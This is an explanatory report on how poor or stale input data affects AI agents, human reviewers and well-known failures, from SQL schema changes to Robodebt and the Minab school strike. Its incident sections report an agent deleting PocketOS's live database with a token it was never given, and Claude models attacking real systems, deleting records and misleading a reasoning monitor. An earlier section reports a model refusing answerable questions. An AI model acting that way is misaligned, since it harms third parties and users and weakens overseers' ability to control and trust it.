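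A language model that read only the release note and the requirements wrote test inputs that worked almost as well as the researchers' own, letting through 7.0% of wrong repairs. The model also labelled each input by whether the old result was still required. When Chen and colleagues discarded the inputs labelled as no longer requiring it, the tests let through 15.7% of wrong repairs, because many of the discarded inputs were the ones that exposed the change. A person who knows the business may therefore need to decide whether it still depends on an old result.

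These results come from well-documented software, where changes are listed in release notes. If a supplier starts quoting prices per box without telling anyone, nobody knows which unusual input to test.

### Database queries after a schema change

Many agents answer questions by writing database queries in SQL. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this after ten kinds of schema change, such as renaming columns or splitting one table into several. The questions stayed the same, and the researchers revised the correct queries where necessary. The table shows the percentage of the models' queries that returned the right result.

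| Schema | GPT-4 | Code Llama, trained on original schemas | Code Llama, trained on varied schemas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47 | 58 | 57 |
| Renamed columns | 45 | 54 | 52 |
| Irrelevant tables added | 48 | 40 | 58 |
| Tables split | 47 | 38 | 46 |
| Tables merged | 45 | 43 | 45 |

Code Llama did worst when new tables were added. Its original training examples had included only relevant tables, so it had learned to combine every table it was given. A query that combines unneeded tables can run normally and still return the wrong answer. Training on varied schemas solved this problem. GPT-4 was less accurate than Code Llama on the original schemas, but the schema changes barely affected it.

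Zhang and colleagues also removed columns or tables that a question needed. After further training, Code Llama correctly reported that information was missing in about 84% of these cases. However, it refused to answer almost 8% of the original questions, even though it had the information it needed. For a company, those refusals would be unnecessary escalations.

The models are several years old, and newer ones should do better. The rows cover different sets of questions, from 1,068 for the original schemas down to 569 for merged tables, so small differences between rows aren't very meaningful. Because the researchers created the schema changes themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often real database schemas change.

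### Clear and cryptic column names

Databases often have columns with names such as "mtbfh", which mean little to anyone who didn't create them. In one test in *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026), 71% of the columns needed to answer questions had abbreviated or coded names, and these columns were harder for search software to find. *SNAILS* (Luoma and Kumar, 2025) found a statistically significant link between the clarity of names and the accuracy of SQL queries written by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

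Such a link could have other causes, since a database with clear names may also be simpler or better documented. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of names by changing nothing else. They copied 30 databases and replaced every table and column name with a code such as "c_06e4c". Their agents had a list of clear business terms, and some also had a lookup tool that gave the column behind each term. In a further version, 213 of the 2,312 written descriptions (9%) still used the old column names. The table shows the percentage of 135 tasks that each agent completed.

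| Agent | Original names | Codes | Codes, some old descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no lookup | 76.8 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with lookup | 88.4 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no lookup | 51.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with lookup | 64.2 | 60.7 | 37.5 |

Cryptic column names did severe damage when the agent had to guess what they meant but very little when it could look them up. For Qwen3.5-27B with the lookup tool, leaving 9% of the descriptions out of date did far more harm than replacing every name with a code. A company that can't rename its columns can get most of the benefit of renaming by keeping an accurate list of what they mean.

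Many of these failures would probably be easy to notice in practice, because a database returns an error when a query uses a column that doesn't exist. An old description is more dangerous if it points to a column that still exists but now holds different data.

Renaming columns to make them clearer is a form of schema drift for every program that uses the old names. *EGREFINE* (2026) describes software that avoids this by leaving the original table alone and putting the clearer names in a separate view of it. A language model suggests the new names, and the software checks whether each one makes queries return better results. If it has no test queries for a column, it keeps the old name.

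### Shared definitions

A name that seems clear may still be ambiguous. "Revenue" might or might not include cancelled orders, and a badly written query for "stock" might add up every daily count this month instead of using the latest one. A semantic layer records the agreed meaning of such terms. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes it as a formal mapping between business concepts and a database's tables and columns, with limits on how a query may combine them.

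*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail database. Each model answered the questions once with only the schema and once with a four-kilobyte document that defined the main terms and explained the data's quirks. The document raised accuracy from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7% across the three models. The differences between models were too small to be reliable in either condition, so providing the document affected accuracy more than the choice among these models did.

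Both authors work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and they wrote the document themselves. But they cite similar results from BIRD, an academic set of database questions. Adding one sentence of background knowledge to each BIRD question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%. The people gained as much as the model, which suggests that the schema left out information that nobody could reliably guess.

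Shared definitions can also change how an agent fails. Rumiantsau and Fokeev summarise a comparison by dbt Labs, another company that sells a semantic layer. With the layer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 84.1% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 90.0% to 98.2%. The remaining failures were typically refusals to answer, whereas failures without the layer were wrong numbers stated confidently. If this holds more widely, shared definitions prevent some silent errors and turn others into escalations.

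That effect probably depends on whether software enforces the definitions. *GROUND* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model the definitions as text and making it comply with them. A purchasing agent that only reads a definition of "available stock" can still misapply it. The models in the Cube experiment made this kind of mistake, and about a third of their answers were wrong. Software that builds queries from agreed definitions can refuse a request that uses an undefined term.

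The largest published gains are hard to interpret. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% accuracy with a semantic layer on a difficult test where the systems it lists without one reached at most 31%. The paper notes that the layer contained knowledge about each database that the other systems lacked. Those systems also used different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the layer alone.

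### Errors in the standard itself

Enforcing definitions can make an agent less reliable if the software that enforces them is too limited. Khoeurn and colleagues compared their lookup tool with a translator that turned requests written in agreed business terms into SQL. Agents did better with the lookup in all eight combinations of model and database, and significantly better in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agents completed 88.4% of one set of tasks with the lookup and 80.0% with the translator. On another set, they completed 83.1% with the lookup and 64.8% with the translator. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company DAQUV.

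In one task, the agent asked about hurricanes and added a filter for certain states. The semantic layer, which was meant to prevent silent errors, had no rule for connecting the two tables, so the translator dropped the filter without warning.

A mapping can also leave out records. Four of the databases stored their records in a separate table for each period, but the semantic layer pointed to only one of those tables. These databases accounted for 25% of the tasks in their set and 35% of the tasks that Gemini failed with the translator but completed with the lookup. An agent cannot correctly total a year's orders from one month's records, though the missing periods may not explain every extra failure.

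A shared format also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool but leaves each developer to decide what the fields mean, which is why agents could make valid calls to the altered servers and still do worse. The same could happen with common health record formats such as FHIR and OMOP. Two hospitals might fill in a standard "discharge date" field differently, one with the day a patient was fit to leave and the other with the day the patient left. The experiments above used business databases and programming tools, so they are weak evidence of how much FHIR and OMOP help an agent that reads medical records.

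An error in a shared definition affects every agent that uses it. Suppose a company has 20 agents, each with its own definition of "available stock", and each definition has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average, one agent will be wrong. If all 20 share a definition with the same 5% chance, the average is still one, but usually none will be wrong and occasionally all of them will. Comparing their answers would not reveal the error, because they would all agree. But the company has only one definition to check, and correcting it fixes all 20 agents.

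## How does input quality change the work of human reviewers?

Reviewers get more cases when inputs are poor, and a single bad source can add many at once. In the few places where researchers have measured both input quality and reviewers' caseloads, better inputs reduced the caseloads. But cleaner data can make reviewers worse at spotting the errors that remain. Most of the evidence comes from medical screening, driverless cars and payments, because companies seldom publish such figures for AI agents.

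### Photographs that software rejects

Several AI systems check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. If a photograph is too poor to read, the system rejects it, and the patient usually has to see an eye specialist. These systems only produce a diagnosis, so they are not agents, but the referral is still an escalation caused by poor data.

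Google Health tested such a system in 11 clinics in Thailand, where about 200 retinal specialists serve 4.5 million patients. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for a result, which the AI system could in principle give in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found that busy clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

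Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. They also had to send patients to another clinic on another day, even when they saw no sign of disease themselves. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers then changed the procedure so that specialists looked at each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but still took specialists' time, though probably less than an appointment would have.

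### What makes a photograph readable

Later studies compared rejection rates under different conditions. *Dilation Before Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Performed in the Primary Care Setting* (Yun, Schell and colleagues, 2024) describes a family clinic in Ohio that began offering pupil-dilating eye drops to patients over 64 and to those whose earlier photographs had failed. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) summarises a study of 1,052 patients in which staff used the drops whenever the first photographs were unreadable.

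Other studies looked at who takes the photographs. A study at Temple University, reported in 2024 by the medical news publication The Hospitalist, compared nine primary care practices, where medical assistants took the photographs, with two eye clinics that had trained photographers. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, followed a medical student learning to use the camera at a German diabetes hospital.

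| Comparison | Share unreadable |
| --- | --- |
| Before and after offering dilation to selected patients (Yun and colleagues) | 36% → 22% |
| Before and after dilating every patient whose photographs failed (American Academy of Ophthalmology) | 45% → 8% |
| Medical assistants and trained photographers (The Hospitalist) | 42.5% and 14.5% |
| The student's first and fourth days (Hunfeld and colleagues) | 46.9% → 0% |

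None of these comparisons was a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of the gaps. For example, staff at the Ohio clinic had more practice by the time they offered dilation. The student photographed only 86 patients, and the unreadable share rose again to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Training alone was also not enough at Temple, where every camera operator had received some, but a few of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains.

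The Ohio clinic best shows the effect on specialists because its policy was to refer patients with an unreadable or positive result. Unreadable results fell by 14 per 100 exams, but the share of exams in which the software detected disease rose from 11% to 18%. If both percentages refer to all exams, referrals fell from about 47 to 40 per 100. That is half the drop in unreadable results, because some patients whose photographs would have been unreadable now had a positive result. The remaining referrals were more useful, since 18 of the 40 followed a positive result, compared with 11 of the 47 before.

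Dilation takes staff time and temporarily blurs the patient's vision, so clinics have a reason not to use it on everyone. Shou, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict who would need it. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, 123 of 241 patients (51%) had no usable result without dilation. Older patients, smokers and people with type 1 diabetes were more likely to be among them. The prediction model would rank a patient whose exam failed as higher risk than one whose exam worked about 76% of the time. A company could similarly use its records to identify the suppliers whose data most often cause escalations, and check their data in advance.

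### Fewer rejections can mean more missed disease

A low rejection rate does not prove that the photographs are good. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested software adapted to a cheaper handheld camera. Staff needed to dilate the pupils of 15.5% of patients, compared with 23.6% in an earlier trial with a tabletop camera, and 95.8% of patients received a diagnosis. But the system detected disease in only 81.5% of the patients who had it, down from 87.2% in the earlier trial.

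The handheld camera photographs a smaller area of the retina at lower contrast. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mainly because the damage lay outside the picture. Expert human graders using the same photographs missed all 14 and nine more. A human reviewer would have needed better photographs to catch the disease in those 14 eyes. Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom work for the companies that make the software and the camera, note that none of the 14 needed immediate treatment. They argue that a cheaper camera can still find more disease overall if more clinics use it.

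The software's own quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that an AI system at a health centre in India accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts, but the system rejected only four of those 50. A manager who looked only at the rejection rate would have thought almost every photograph was good.

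### Addresses in international payments

Banks compare the names and addresses in each payment with lists of people and places under sanctions. When the software finds a possible match, an employee has to decide whether it is real. An address written as free text causes false matches because the software cannot easily tell a street name from a country name. For example, it might flag a payment to someone on Cuba Street in Wellington as a payment to Cuba.

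ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages, has separate fields for the name, street, town and country. Swift, the network that many banks use to exchange payment messages, estimates that more precise screening with this format could reduce false matches by 25–30%. At a bank with 1,000 false matches a day, that would save 250 to 300 reviews. But Swift promotes the standard, and its estimate does not come from counting matches before and after the change. Swift also expects structured addresses to reduce repairs and manual interventions.

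Banks adopted the format without always filling in the fields. More than 98% of payment instructions on the network now use ISO 20022, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Swift Extends Deadline for Structured Addresses in ISO 20022 Payments*. Yet in Swift's figures for one April before a November 2026 deadline, 61.2% of payments still had an unstructured payer address. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, warns that differences in how countries use the standard could reduce some of its benefits.

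Swift had planned to stop accepting unstructured addresses in November 2026, and it warned that payments without at least a partly structured address might be rejected or delayed. The Paypers reported that Swift extended the deadline because institutions in every region were not ready. Enforcing the original date could have increased manual work at first, because staff would have had to repair payments rejected for messy addresses that used to pass.

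### Why agents stop to ask

The largest published set of data on why an agent stops comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its programming agent, by the reason the agent stopped. These were common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
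| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Missing information accounts for 13% of stops if it covers only vague or incomplete requests, and 46% if it also covers missing access and diagnostic information. However, an agent that needs a test result may be working normally, with no defect in its data.

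The list has no category for wrong, out-of-date or contradictory data. Such cases may fall under other categories or be too rare to list, or they may be missing because an agent that does not notice a bad value has no reason to stop. When users interrupted the agent, their most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections. This suggests that people often had to supply information the agent had not asked for, which fits the earlier evidence that agents often fail to ask for what they lack.

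At Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better input data could have contributed, but so could better models, a better product or more skilled users, and Anthropic did not separate these causes.

No published study measures how often AI agents escalate before and after a company improves its data. The experiment with repaired tables described earlier measured whether answers were correct, but not whether the models asked for help. A company could test this directly by running the same cases twice, once with the original records and once with repaired ones, and counting the escalations and wrong actions each time.

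Poor record-keeping may be one reason nobody has published such a comparison. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, observe that when a person changes an agent's work, the only record may be a chat thread or a ticket comment. Some systems also cannot distinguish an agent that declined to decide from one that timed out. Shahid and colleagues propose a standard way to record these events, including the reason for each change. Without such records, a company can't tell which escalations began with bad data.

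### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Input defects are hardest on reviewers when one cause affects many cases at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed dark signals more than 7,000 times that day. Requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

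Each confirmation request may have been sensible by itself. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. This outage put out traffic lights across a large part of the city at once, and waiting made matters worse because a stopped car could block others. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff might also need to free certain cars before others could move. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

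Waymo paused its service, then began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This information is a kind of metadata that explains why a traffic light is out, and one such fact can replace many separate confirmations from staff. Waymo did not report how many requests its staff received or how long cars waited, and it gave no evidence on whether cars make more mistakes when they send fewer requests.

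### Capacity and waiting time

Suppose a company's reviewers can handle 600 cases a day. They can keep up with the 480 daily escalations in the earlier worked example, but with the 624 that the extra gate produced, their backlog grows by 24 cases a day. After five working weeks, 600 cases are waiting, which is a full day's work.

Delays become long well before reviewers reach their limit. In a simple model of a queue, the average time between a case arriving and a reviewer finishing it is

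time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 480 arrivals a day, this is 1/120 of a day, or four minutes of an eight-hour day. With 570 arrivals, it is 1/30 of a day, or 16 minutes. A 19% increase in arrivals therefore makes each case take four times as long. Preventing 30 of the 570 escalations, or about 5%, would halve the time to eight minutes.

The formula treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer. It also assumes that cases arrive independently and that review time follows a particular distribution. With ten reviewers who take an average of eight minutes per case, the wait still rises steeply near full capacity. The average wait before a reviewer opens a case goes from under two minutes with 480 arrivals to about 13 minutes with 570.

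Cases do not arrive independently when they share a bad source. Suppose a fault in the price table causes 1,000 extra escalations in one day. Averaged over a year of 250 working days, that is only four a day, so the problem barely shows in the annual figures. But at the end of that day, 880 cases are waiting, and a new one will take about a day and a half to reach a reviewer. The team can review only 120 extra cases a day, so it needs more than a week to catch up.

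Hiring enough reviewers for the day with the most escalations would leave most of them idle on other days. It is cheaper to group escalations by data source, so that one reviewer can see that 1,000 orders depend on the same price table, pause those orders and correct the table once. This requires each escalation to include the origin of its data, which is another reason to store the origin with each record.

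### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Reviewers can make poor decisions even when there are enough of them. Alert fatigue, a familiar problem in hospitals, is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that did not matter. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, but repeatedly dismissing warnings can become a habit.

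Data repairs can make alert fatigue better or worse, depending on what they remove from the queue. In the worked example, 290 of the 480 escalations (60%) involve a real defect. Repairing most of the visible defects cuts the total to 269, but only 74 of those (28%) involve a real defect, because the agent still escalates some clean cases. Reviewers have much less work, but most of the cases they see are false alarms. Structured payment addresses should have the opposite effect, since they remove false matches and leave the genuine ones. A company that repairs its data may therefore need to adjust how readily its agent escalates.

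Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists 50 breast scans along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The scans contained the evidence the radiologists needed to check the suggestions. Defective data may not, as when a price table has no date to show whether its prices are current, so reviewers of agents may do even worse with such data.

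When an agent presents a finished order for approval, the quantity it chose may influence the reviewer. This is less likely if the reviewer decides on a quantity before seeing the agent's. Deciding first takes longer, so a company might require it only for expensive orders or for a random sample.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they were still monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. It argues against requiring approval for every action because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. However, the data do not include how many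 errors either group missed. Software is also easier to test than most office work, so a purchasing manager who stopped approving each order might have more trouble noticing a wrong one.

### When errors become rare

People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who almost always find nothing tend to stop looking sooner.

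Cleaner data could therefore lead reviewers to miss a larger share of errors, even as fewer bad orders get through. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 finished orders a day and miss errors at the same rates as the people in the experiment. If 100 orders are wrong, they miss 16% of them, or 16 orders. If data repairs reduce the wrong orders to ten, they miss 30%, or three orders. Even if they then stopped catching errors altogether, only ten bad orders would get through, fewer than the 16 before the repairs. These numbers are only an illustration, because checking an order differs from searching a picture.

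A sudden new defect is the greater danger. If a warehouse changes its units and 200 orders are wrong the next day, reviewers used to clean data might miss 60, compared with 32 for reviewers used to frequent errors. Reviewers would probably become more careful once they noticed the problem, but some of the wrong orders might have shipped by then.

Rare errors also make it hard to tell whether review is working. In Navarre, Spain, family doctors screened 22,962 sets of eye photographs with help from an AI system. They never identified a sight-threatening case that the system had missed, according to *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025). The study takes this as a sign that the system could safely do the first round of screening alone, which would reduce human reviews of photograph sets from 26,318 to 6,125.

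The system may well be that good, but the doctors would also have found no missed cases if they had overlooked the same ones as the software. The prevalence effect and automation bias make that more likely. The evidence would be stronger if specialists who didn't know the software's verdict had examined a random sample of the cases it cleared.

### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding seeded test cases, each with a known error. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If ten of 1,000 daily orders are wrong, adding 40 seeded cases raises the share with an error from 1% to almost 5% and adds only 4% to the reviewers' work. The seeded cases should counter the prevalence effect as well as measure it.

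If reviewers catch 28 of the 40 seeded errors, that suggests a catch rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. Five days of similar results would narrow the margin to about six points. The seeded errors also have to resemble the real ones. If they are all blank fields and impossible dates, reviewers will score well and still miss out-of-date prices. The company needs a reliable way to remove the test orders before anyone sends them to a supplier.

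Seeded cases show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the company already knows about. Auditing a random sample of finished orders can reveal other kinds, but only if the sample is large enough. In the worked example, the agent acts on 9,520 cases a day and gets 126 of them wrong, or 1.3%. A sample of 100 would have about a one in four chance of containing no errors, so a clean result would mean little. With 225 cases, that chance falls to about 5%.

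## Which failures of deployed systems began in the data?

Several well-documented failures involved information that was out of date, ambiguous or false, but bad information was never the only cause. Each organisation also ignored a warning or lacked a check that could have caught the problem. Two of the cases below concern government software that followed fixed rules, one concerns a military system in which officers prepared the targets, and the others concern agents built on language models.

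### Annual income and fortnightly benefits

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the scheme used yearly income from tax records. As Information Age explains, the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, it automatically raised a debt.

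Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies and claims benefits for the other half. The student's annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The student correctly reported no income while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden $13,000. A search for typing errors would find nothing, because the annual total is accurate, but the total does not show when the student earned the money, which the decision depends on.

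An article at Austaxpolicy, whose author wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, makes the same point about people without steady full-time hours. Students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts on averaged income alone for almost three more years.

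According to Information Age, 526,000 people received robodebt notices. *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, published in Mortgage Business, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Some people took out loans or drew down their retirement savings to pay.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) concluded that income averaging, as the government used it, did not produce accurate results. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Dated income records would have prevented many of the false debts, as would a decision not to act on undated records.

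### Fraud findings without human review

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. The state designed it to work without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state review had found 93% of the automated fraud findings to be wrong.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a further group of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015. Of those the agency had reviewed that year, it confirmed 52.5% and reversed 47.5%. The two reviews covered different cases, so neither gives the error rate for the whole system.

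FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The unemployment agency did not promise until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016, the state's Auditor General also told the agency to explain more clearly why it was accusing someone. People who do not know why they are accused cannot point to the wrong record behind the accusation, so the data is harder to correct.

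According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people whose claims were valid. Many had to pay money back, and in 2022 the state settled a class-action lawsuit for $20 million.

These figures count wrong findings but are not broken down by cause. A wrong wage record and a badly written rule can produce the same false accusation. MiDAS is therefore good evidence of the harm unreviewed decisions can do, but weak evidence of how much of that harm began in the data.

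### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission gave similar figures and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

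The building once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, so its record was at least nine years out of date. Officers at Central Command, which oversees US operations in the region, reportedly set the target coordinates without checking the label against current images or intelligence. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) also reports that a preliminary military investigation traced the mistake to outdated agency data.

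A letter published by Senator Kaine's office cites reports that an analyst questioned the label as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the school as a target.

The military had also cut back work that might have exposed the error. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

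AI's role is less clear. The Maven Smart System, a military intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although planners may have prepared many of them well in advance. O'Connor notes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

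Officers who trusted the same label could have made the same mistake without any AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes would catch a similar error only if the software received evidence newer than the label.

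### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) relies largely on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was a programming assistant from Cursor that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane had given it explicit safety rules.

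The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. The failure then unfolded in these steps:

1. The agent found that its login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed any operation at the hosting company, including deletion.
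3. It sent a command to delete a volume whose name was the same in the test system and the live one.
4. The hosting company's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the live database along with its backup.

The incident took nine seconds. Rental companies lost reservations and new customer sign-ups, and Crane was still working to restore the service 30 hours later.

The shared name is a data defect, much like a customer number that refers to two people. A unique name might have saved the database. But the agent also searched for a token that nobody had given it for this task, which is hard to blame on the data.

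### Tests that were connected to the internet

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 began with instructions that wrongly told Claude models they had no internet access. A misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models were taking part in security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. None of the instructions specified which computers they were allowed to attack.

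The consequences differed between models, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026):

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had a name similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
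- **An internal research model** broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

No person stopped these runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the incidents later by searching its transcripts. Its first search missed one because it mistakenly did not include a set of runs with internet access.

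In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this description had given too much weight to what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In its fuller investigation, Anthropic changed some of the evidence and reran the models from points in the original transcripts.

These reruns show how much the false premise contributed in each case. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so missing information seems to explain much of its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real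 system.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions. The two problems it identified were biased reasoning about the evidence and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. However, it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

A separate case supports the view that the false statement was only part of the cause. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, staff deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model still took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

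The false premise could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that nothing was real misled it too. Monitors that block dangerous actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### How common are such failures?

These cases cannot show what share of failures begins in the data, since most became known because the harm was large or public. *Data Quality for AI Agent Harnesses* (Winks, 2026), published on the website of the data management software vendor Atlan, attributes 27% of AI agent failures in production to data quality. Only "scope creep", the gradual expansion of a project's aims, ranks higher, at 34%. Winks credits the 27% figure to a firm called Digital Applied but does not say how many failures the firm examined or how it determined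 their causes.

The 27% also seems to be a share of the agent projects that never reached sustained operation, rather than of failures in use. Winks takes it from an analysis in which 88% of projects never reached that stage. If both figures were right, data problems would have ended about 24% of all projects (0.88 × 0.27). But if a company abandons a purchasing agent because its price tables are in disorder, the agent never places a wrong order. Some of those cancellations may even have been good decisions that prevented silent errors.

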